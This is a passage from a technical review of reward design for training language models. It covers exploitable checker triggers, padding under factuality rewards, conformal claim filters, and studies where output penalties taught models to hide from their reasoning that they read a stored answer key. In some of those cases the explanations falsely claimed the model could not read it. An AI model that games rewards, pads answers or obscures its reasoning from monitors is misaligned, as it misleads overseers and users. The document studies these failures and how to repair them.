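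The problem was hard to predict from the checkers' initial error rates. On the DeepScaleR problems, random guessing had a precision of 0.07, so about 7% of the rejected answers were right. Together with the two checkers' precision and recall on these problems, this implies that the original model accepted about 1.6% of wrong answers and the fine-tuned model about 2%.

Deliberate attacks also showed no consistent difference between the two checkers. Gibberish fooled the original model 21% of the time and the fine-tuned one 11%, while symbols such as "{" fooled them 24% and 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original checker. But both runs started from the same policy, so it may have found one weakness rather than another by chance.

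Other judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which language models approved a response that was only a colon. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Egashira and colleagues call a checker's errors *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the problem or on what the output contains. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

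Let f be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and n the probability that it rejects a right one. With random errors, a right answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f. If r is the true reward, 1 or 0, both cases fit one formula:

average reward = f + (1 − f − n) · r.

If a share p of the group is right, the group's average reward is about f + (1 − f − n) · p. Subtracting it removes f and leaves

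average advantage = (1 − f − n) · (r − p).

Without checker errors, an answer's advantage would be r − p, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Random errors multiply this training signal by 1 − f − n, where f is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and n is the share of right answers it rejects. If f is 10% and n is 20%, the signal is 70% of its normal size and still favours right answers. If f and n add up to 1, no signal remains, and if they add up to more than 1, training makes right answers rarer.

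GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the checker's errors change. Suppose the model is right 25% of the time. If the checker rejects half of the right answers, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers shrinks to 65% of its error-free size. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, the gap shrinks to 45%, although 1 − f − n is 0.5 in both cases. For a model that is right 80% of the time, false negatives shrink the gap more, to 41%, compared with 67% for false positives.

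With a KL penalty, a smaller reward lowers final accuracy instead of only slowing learning. Multiplying the reward by 0.7 while keeping β at 0.5 has the same effect on the optimum as raising β to 0.71. In the earlier example, where the reference model is right 40% of the time, this lowers the optimal policy's accuracy from 83% to 73%.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The arithmetic experiments compared both kinds of error with all other conditions equal. The table gives accuracy after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

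| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did some damage, especially for OLMo, but every false positive that the model could trigger did more. Once nearly all of a model's outputs contained the trigger, they received a reward of 1 whether or not the arithmetic was right, which left the model little to learn from.

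The "python" trigger was far worse than "Certainly" because models trained with it wrote what looked like a program and then invented its output. Models trained with the "Certainly" trigger opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that outputs containing a trigger would get from an exact checker. They trained models with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. These three runs show the pattern.

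| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had about the same disadvantage but was rarer, and it disappeared before the model could exploit it. A trigger has no effect if the model never writes it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" and trained as if the checker were exact.

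Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger less reliable. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training was close to normal.

A difference in average reward may explain this. If the outputs with invented code are almost always wrong, they earn an average reward equal to the trigger's reliability, while honest arithmetic earns its own accuracy. When the trigger always works, honest arithmetic can't earn more. When it works 80% of the time, honest arithmetic earns more only once its accuracy passes 80%, which Qwen could just about reach. When it works 50% of the time, honest arithmetic earns more from early in training. Even before training, Qwen solved 53.3% of the problems when the team sampled its answers with less randomness.

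### Choosing a repair

**A strict format** takes little effort to require, and it removed the worst exploit in *ScalePRM*. It rejects right answers in the wrong format, but a model can usually learn to avoid these rejections. When the arithmetic checker required the `\[` marker, Qwen lost only half a point, but OLMo lost nearly nine. Training on formatted examples first should reduce the loss, since almost any model can learn to write one box. Rahman and colleagues used 113,000 formatted examples.

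A strict checker can't help when it accepts no natural form of the answer. If it rejects every answer in some area of mathematics, the model learns nothing there.

**Tolerant comparison** recovers such answers, and ignoring full stops and spaces around an answer carries almost no risk. Numerical tolerance is riskier. The three-comparison configuration that Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. This is a particular problem for counting questions, where answers are often large and off-by-one mistakes are common.

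In the arithmetic experiments, the same tolerance stalled training of an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and every wider tolerance made its accuracy collapse. Whole numbers and fractions therefore need an exact comparison by value, which still treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Tolerance is appropriate for questions that require a rounded answer.

The width of the tolerance doesn't reliably predict the damage. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, perhaps because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

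A two-stage checker, which adds a model to a fixed program, can match equivalent answers such as 45° and π/4 that are hard to cover with rules. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second stage averaged 57.3% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% for the fixed program alone. Training took 25.7% longer. Both scores come from the best checkpoints of single runs, and two of the six tests account for nearly two-thirds of the gain. On science questions, where the fixed program missed about half of the right answers, a different second-stage model raised the score from 41.4% to 45.0%.

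After training with the fine-tuned model that accepted "{", the policy averaged only 55.6% on maths, and it scored 35.9% on the science questions, slightly below its score before training. The second stage checks every answer that the fixed program rejects, including nearly all the wrong ones, so its false positives matter more than its recall.

Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify-3B, a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Their main attacks fooled it at most 1.1% of the time. When they used it as the second stage in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. This was also a single run, and a stronger policy might still find a weakness.

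An accurate but resource-intensive checker can also replace the usual one on some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept writing the trigger but also learned to do the sum correctly.

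## Long answers split into claims before fact-checking

A program can check a maths solution by comparing its final answer with a reference, but a biography makes dozens of statements, usually some true and some false. Fact-checking programs therefore use a processing step g that splits the text into short claims, and then check each claim separately. The metric m is usually the share of claims that a source supports.

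### How FActScore and VeriScore work

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes such a score for biographies. A language model splits the text into short statements, each containing one piece of information. A language model then judges whether each statement is true, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. When people did the checking, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

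*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the method to other kinds of text. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it skips advice, opinions and fiction. The model that extracts the claims also gets the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a language model uses up to ten results to label the claim supported or unsupported.

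VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so an unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest.

### What the list of claims leaves out

The human annotators for FActScore could label a statement irrelevant, and the published scores match a calculation that counts irrelevant statements against the model. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant". These add up to 85.8%, and 50.0/85.8 gives the reported 58.3%. The automatic version checks only whether a statement is true, so a true but irrelevant one counts in the model's favour. A later metric, SAFE, had a separate relevance check. Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because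 it was slow and also removed claims worth checking.

Every claim has the same weight, regardless of its emphasis in the answer. SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Each of the four counts as much as a claim about why the house matters.

Shuffling the sentences of a biography would hardly change its score if the pronouns were first replaced with names, because splitting the text would still produce the same claims.

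Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision despite its omissions. It covers her parents, her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's reign, but not how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

### One true claim against 45 out of 50

Let F be the number of supported claims and T the total. An answer whose only claim is supported has a precision F/T of 1.0, while an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.9. Training on precision alone would therefore favour the single claim, although most users would prefer the longer answer.

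Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, used this reward instead:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term is a smoothed precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and helpful. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table shows the first two terms for both answers, before and after adding ten true but irrelevant claims.

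| Answer | F/T | F/(T + 1) | With detail term, λ = 0.01 | With detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true claim of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 45 true claims of 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| 1 of 1, plus 10 irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 45 of 50, plus 10 irrelevant | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

Smoothing puts the two original answers in the right order, but it also rewards padding, because adding a true claim always raises F/(T + 1), by (T + 1 − F)/((T + 1)(T + 2)). Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to the one-claim answer makes it score higher than the unpadded answer, which has 45 relevant facts. The detail term increases the reward for padding because it counts irrelevant claims too.

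Adding a claim raises the expected smoothed precision only when the claim's probability of being supported is above F/(T + 1). For the answer with 45 true claims out of 50, that threshold is 88%. A relevant detail that the model has a 70% chance of getting right therefore lowers the expected score, while an off-topic textbook fact raises it. With λ at 0.1, the detail term lowers the threshold to about 79%, so some riskier claims also raise the expected score.

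### An answer about immigration law

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information about immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about that subject. The answer scored high on VeriScore for precision and detail, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

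The threshold explains why training naturally produces this. A small model knows little about Wildes, so any specific claim about him is risky, while general statements about immigration law are safe.

### Training with three terms

The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and had a larger model write 7,000 factual questions. The small model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, reasoning before each answer, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision for each question. They then trained it with GRPO on the remaining questions, using four answers per question. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for GRPO training, so the team ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

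For the final tests, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore program and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means GPT-4o preferred the two models' answers equally often. The main model used μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so its reward had no explicit detail term.

| Benchmark | Precision, before → after | Supported claims, before → after | Win rate |
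|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (objects in many fields) | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA (information requests) | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact (user instructions) | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard (difficult questions) | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard (difficult user prompts) | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
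| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

On average, precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, without a loss of helpfulness. Precision and detail improved most on Factory-Hard, the only benchmark where GPT-4o preferred the starting model. Padding would produce this pattern, but a single benchmark is weak evidence, and biographies improved on all three measures.

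The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. It reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The team had chosen the pairs for precision and similar length, without testing for relevance, so the algorithm may not be the main reason for the lower win rate.

The comparison of reward mixes separates the terms more clearly. These are averages over the six benchmarks.

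| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
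| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Smoothed precision alone made the answers less helpful, though it did not shorten them. Adding the detail term raised both factual measures and lowered the win rate further. On VeriScore alone, this reward would have ranked first of the five. When the team read its answers, it found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

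The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. With a heavier weight on detail, the win rate fell below 50% again. Unsupported claims also rose from 10.8 to 17.0, as expected with a lower threshold for adding uncertain claims.

All these results come from automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because checking long answers by hand is expensive. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

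### The reproduction study

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues'. On a common benchmark, almost none of the five produced a significant improvement over the Llama model they all started from.

FAITH, one of the other methods, shows the one-claim problem in practice. It trains on short answers, and its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. They had the highest precision of any method, 37% compared with 35% for the starting model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims. They scored lowest on VeriScore's own formula, which combines precision with the number of supported claims relative to a target.

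With Chen and colleagues' method, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on Alpaca-Fact, while the number of supported claims fell on both. This does not refute the original result, because Amatya and colleagues' reproduction ran 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They treat it as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method.

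They call a claim *filler* if evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. About two fifths of the long answers contained filler, and answers with more of it earned a higher average reward under Chen and colleagues' formula. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer had a smoothed precision of 0.93. If the model had only admitted ignorance, the answer would have contained no claims and scored 0. Other answers moved from a humorist called Shaolin to the Shaolin Temple, and from Alexandre Hohagen to the origin of the name Alexandre.

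These examples show that filler can raise the reward, but the study does not show that training made filler more common. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward was at the low end. Subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives 1.1 filler claims per biography for that model and 1.4 for the starting model. On Alpaca-Fact, the trained model has 4.4 per answer and the starting model has 4.0.

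The amount of filler is also uncertain. A language model judged relevance, and two of the researchers independently checked a sample of its labels. On claims where the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, so the true share of answers with filler is probably below two fifths.

### Did the relevance term repair the problem?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the term reversed much of the average loss of helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues compared training with and without the term and found no measurable benefit, but they trained so little that neither version moved far from the starting model. The five drifting answers they print come from the run without the term.

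The judge's preference is worth at most 0.1, however much of the answer is irrelevant, which suggests that padding would still raise the scores of some answers. Suppose that padding always loses this bonus. Ten irrelevant claims would raise an answer with one true claim from 0.50 to 0.92, a net gain of 0.32 after the lost bonus. An entirely true answer with nine or more claims could never gain enough to make up for the loss. The answer with 45 true claims out of 50 would need about 290 irrelevant claims before padding raised its overall score.

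The relevance term should therefore work well when the model knows a lot about the subject and poorly when it knows little, as with Wildes and Suarez. So it probably fixed the problem for most questions but not for obscure ones. A larger μ would fix it for more questions, but would also make the reward depend more on a judge that can make mistakes.

Another option is to test each claim for relevance before counting it. If the program drops irrelevant claims, the padded one-claim answer goes back to 0.50 and padding gains nothing. If it counts them as unsupported, as the human FActScore labels effectively did, the answer falls to 1/12, or 0.08. Counting them as unsupported discourages padding more, but it would also discourage useful context if the relevance judge is often wrong when it rejects a claim, so dropping them is safer until the judge improves.

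### Rewards with a checklist or a test for triviality

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Baidu, compared answers with a checklist of facts for each question. To build the checklist, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from the original model, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer covers. If the checklist contained only facts about Wildes, facts about immigration law would not add to this part of the reward. The checklist restores some of what is lost when answers are split into claims, because omissions now lower the reward and trivial facts are not on the list.

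They tested each part of the reward separately and together on a 14-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the truth of the claims raised precision on LongFact from 0.685 to 0.793, but the win rate over the original model was 36.8%. With the checklist alone, the win rate was 95.0%, but precision fell to 0.672. Their preferred mix gave a precision of 0.704 and a win rate of 94.6%. The win rates look better than Chen and colleagues' partly because the original model had no training as an assistant.

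A checklist can contain only what the original model produced in those eight samples. If the model has almost no information about a person, the checklist may be nearly empty, and the relevance term handles this same case badly.

Li and colleagues also found that counting claims helped. In a model already fine-tuned on worked examples, training on FActScore alone gave a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact, and adding the number of claims raised it to 70.3%. Adding a detail term had the opposite effect in Chen and colleagues' study. This may be because the answers from Li and colleagues' model covered few facts and left relevant material to add, while smoothed precision had already lengthened the answers from Chen and colleagues' model and the extra claims were mostly padding.

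*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines answers written from retrieved documents, where scoring each statement separately rewards copying from the source. It cites earlier work on search engines that write answers, which found that more precise citations were associated with more copying and less usefulness to readers. To exclude trivially true sentences, it tests each sentence against the question alone. For the question about Wildes, this test should remove "Leon Wildes is a person" but keep a true statement about visas.

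### Claim filters that change what users receive

Scoring an answer leaves its false and irrelevant claims in place. Some systems instead delete doubtful claims before users see the answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a filter that controls how often any false claim remains in the answer.

GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, and the program gives each a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five additional answers contain it. The program deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. To set the threshold, people label the claims in the answers to n sample questions. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that deletes every false claim. It sorts these n thresholds in ascending order and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the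 accepted error rate.

With 49 sample questions and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 40th smallest value. A new question from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 50, so there is at least an 80% chance that the threshold is high enough for it. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) states the guarantee as a probability of at most α that the filtered answer contains any false claim. The sample questions and the new one must be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same mix in no particular order. The guarantee is an average over questions, so false claims can get through more often on hard ones.

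The filter raised the share of GPT-4 biographies with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. On a set of real Google queries, it raised the share of answers with no false claim by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of them.

The text left after filtering can be true and still serve the user badly. GPT-4's answer about John Estes listed four people of that name and said it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, with no sign that there might be others. In a maths answer, GPT-4 got one of three terms wrong, and therefore also the sum. The filter kept the two correct terms, so the user got no result. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out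 that Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer as factual whenever each claim is factual by itself, and it proposes a coherence standard for reasoning.

Stricter targets can remove most of the claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested a similar filter on systems that search for documents in several steps before they answer. At a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers met the standard, compared with 56% to 76% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers contained anything. Empty answers count as meeting the standard because they contain no false claims.

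The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions. The last column leaves out empty answers.

| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers not empty | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
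| TriviaQA | 90% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

A stricter target made the answers that survived filtering more reliable on TriviaQA, but mainly produced more empty answers on Natural Questions. The filter's confidence score measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved documents, which apparently did little there to separate supported claims from unsupported ones. Each set had only 60 questions, so the percentages are uncertain, especially where few answers survived.

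If users receive only the filtered answer, a developer could reasonably compute the training reward from the filtered text. But the reward should not be the success rate that the guarantee covers, because a model could raise that rate by writing answers that the filter deletes completely, as Composer avoided failures by making broken tool calls. The developer would also have to set the threshold again after training, because the guarantee would no longer apply once the sample answers used to set it came from a different model.

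## Reasoning removed before the answer is scored

A reasoning model writes its working, or *chain of thought*, between a pair of markers and then writes an answer. The processing step g deletes everything between the markers, and the metric scores the rest for correctness, style or safety. Unlike the text a claim filter deletes, which is part of the finished answer, the chain of thought is supposed to help produce the answer.

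Developers remove the working before scoring for two reasons. First, users mainly want the answer, which is why Guo and colleagues scored only DeepSeek-R1's final summary for helpfulness. Second, leaving the working unscored is meant to keep it a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that could read the working predicted misbehaviour and other properties of a model much better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. OpenAI compares the working to private thought. Training never penalises the model for what it writes there, so the model should have no incentive to leave anything out.

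This second reason relies on the false assumption that a reward computed from the answer doesn't affect the working. The update applies to every token, including those that g removes.

### Penalties on the answer that changed the working

In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects activate a detector, decided whether a new object would, and gave its answer with a short explanation. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each use of the word "detector" in the explanation reduced the reward slightly, up to a maximum penalty. The penalty did not apply to the model's reasoning, but the word became rarer there too, and in some runs it disappeared.

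A second task asked for the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones. The model submitted its answer by running a checking program, and could also run other commands. The team had added a random number to the stored answer, so an honest calculation always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer or change the program. When the team penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the explanations, the phrase almost vanished from the working as well. The model still read the variable of that name and solved the task as often as before, so its working had become a worse record of what it did.

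The team then replaced the banned phrase with a language-model judge that scored whether the explanations mentioned reading the checking program. The judge received neither the working nor the commands, but references to reading the program still became rarer in the working. In most transcripts, the model read the program and, in the same turn, claimed in its explanation that it could not.

### Why the penalty spreads

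The team calls this effect *feedback spillover* and proposes two mechanisms.

Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so if the reasoning mentions a detector, the explanation probably will too. Reasoning that avoids the word therefore tends to lead to a better reward, and training reinforces it.

The idealised optimum under a KL penalty already contains this mechanism. Let w be the working, a the answer and r(a) the reward. Then

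π_opt(w) = π_ref(w) · (average of exp(r(a)/β) over the answers that follow w) / Z.

Suppose the reference model uses the word in 60% of its working. The word appears in 70% of the answers that follow such working and in 20% of the other answers. Using the word in the answer reduces the reward by 1, and β is 0.5. At the optimum, the share of answers with the word falls from 50% to 12%, and the share of working with it falls from 60% to 42%, even though only the answer is scored.

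The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model trained to write safe-looking answers may learn to write safe-looking text everywhere. In a comment on the note, Tomek Korbak points out that penalising one word might lower its probability in every context. That explanation fits the judge experiment less well, because the judge did not penalise a fixed word.

The idealised optimum has no such effect, because it keeps the reference model's distribution over working for any given answer. In the example, 36% of the answers without the word follow working that contains it, whatever the value of β, so the word's frequency in the working can't fall below 36%. Something besides this reweighting probably removed "detector" in the runs where it disappeared, unless the original model almost never used the word in its working when it left it out of the explanation.

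### Separate models and separate rewards

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) extends the note and gives a remedy for each mechanism.

To avoid sharing parameters, the team uses one model for the working (the "mind") and another for the answer (the "face"). Updates to the face can't change the parameters that produce the working.

To deal with the dependence between tokens, the team sends each part of the reward only to the tokens it concerns, which they call *reward targeting*. Let c be the reward for completing the task and s the penalty on the answer's wording, a negative number. The ordinary update follows

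(c + s) · [∇ log π(w) + ∇ log π(a | w)],

and the targeted one follows

c · ∇ log π(w) + (c + s) · ∇ log π(a | w).

Task success still influences how the working is trained, but the penalty no longer affects its tokens directly. Each remedy is incomplete on its own. The penalty still affects the mind through s if two models are trained with the ordinary update, and changes to the answer still alter parameters that the working uses if the targeted update is applied to a single model.

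In the example above, using both would leave the word in 60% of the working, as before, provided that nothing else in the reward depends on it. The drawback is that slightly more answers would contain the word, about 16% instead of 12%, because the face would have to omit it even when the working had used it.

The team tested both remedies in three settings and averaged ten runs for each condition.

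| Setting | What the penalty targeted | Effect on the working | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a checking program, Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the program or reading its code | Mentions became rarer | No spillover, reward still high |
| Factoring a derivative, Qwen-14B | Writing out the expanded derivative | It disappeared | Most of it returned, same reward |
| Questions with a hint, Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Mentions became much rarer | Mentions preserved, reward near 0 |

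The abstract calls the remedies a Pareto improvement, which means that legibility or performance improves without the other getting worse. That fits the first two settings but not the third, where each remedy also lowered the reward when used alone. The reward there is the sum of the task score and the penalty, so a total near 0 could mean wrong answers, or right answers that still mentioned the hint.

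Unlike the other two tasks, the derivative task shows that a penalty on the answer can change the method a model uses in its working. The team accepts that this is not a case of working that conceals a behaviour, because the penalised behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative, and a model whose working lacks the expansion did not write it there. On the hint questions, the correct option was random, so the model could get a high score only by using the hint, but its working did not mention the hint.

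### Objections to the first experiments

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed several caveats in a comment on the research note. The cheating needed little or no reasoning. With only one task, the model could learn habits specific to it. The task was designed so that only cheating could earn the task reward. The penalty also came about as close as possible to grading the reasoning without reading it, because the judge evaluated explanations of what the model was doing, with the commands removed.

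Shah also questioned the size of the effect. The judge's score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the share of tasks passed dropped by 11 percentage points. The lower pass rate might mean that rewards of this kind make a model less competitive, or that the penalty reduced cheating.

The note's first author agreed with the caveats but replied that those runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the score for the working fell to 0.05 and the model passed 87% of tasks, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. If that average refers to the penalised runs, the unpenalised ones passed about 94%, so longer training recovered only part of the lost performance. The team had not searched hard for the effect, since the two banned phrases were the first they tried, although the judge's instructions took several attempts.

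The later paper answers the objection about a single task better than the objection about artificial tasks. The best evidence from realistic training is more reassuring. OpenAI followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that the model's reasoning became easier to monitor early on and did not become materially harder to monitor afterwards. Two runs is a small sample, and an average over many tests could miss a change in one narrow topic. OpenAI also lists indirect pressures that could still do harm, including limits on the length of the reasoning and random drift during training.

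### Working that doesn't affect the answer

Even without a penalty on wording, a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) define two measures of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the working. The program cuts the working after k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens of working,

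CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, here between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. Suppose the model gives its final answer with probability 0.9 after all the working. If p_k is already 0.9 from the first token, CIR is 0. If p_k is 0.1 for the first half of the working and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

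*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the working alone. A program deletes the stated answer from the working. GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because working with missing steps can still pass.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. Accuracy rose, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the working short hardly changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

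Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model to answer immediately, to test whether the working had helped. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote working was on average about 5 points less accurate than this copy. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. So training seems to preserve useful working mainly where the model needs it. This could reconcile the result with the earlier finding that rewarding only the answer improves reasoning in mathematics, where the model usually needs the intermediate steps.

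CIR can fall even if the text of the working stays the same. If training makes the model better at answering without working, p_k rises at the start and the later steps matter less. A low score therefore doesn't show that the steps are false or badly written, but a developer who reads them to learn how the model chose its answer may be misled. On some tasks the text did get worse. When the model transformed matrices, for example, its working often shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices, which would be little use to a student on the tutoring site.

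### Repairs by example and by reward

Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning fixed much of this. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, explain its solutions as if to a student, and trained the small model on those explanations without the final answers. The table gives approximate values after reinforcement learning.

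| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Without examples, the model may have been unable to produce useful reasoning that a reward for correct answers could reinforce.

The second repair adds either CIR or SR, with a weight of 1, to the reward for a right answer, and needs no examples. To save computation, the team measured CIR at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as when rewarding right answers alone. On tasks that the starting model almost never solved, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it adds no information about how to solve them.

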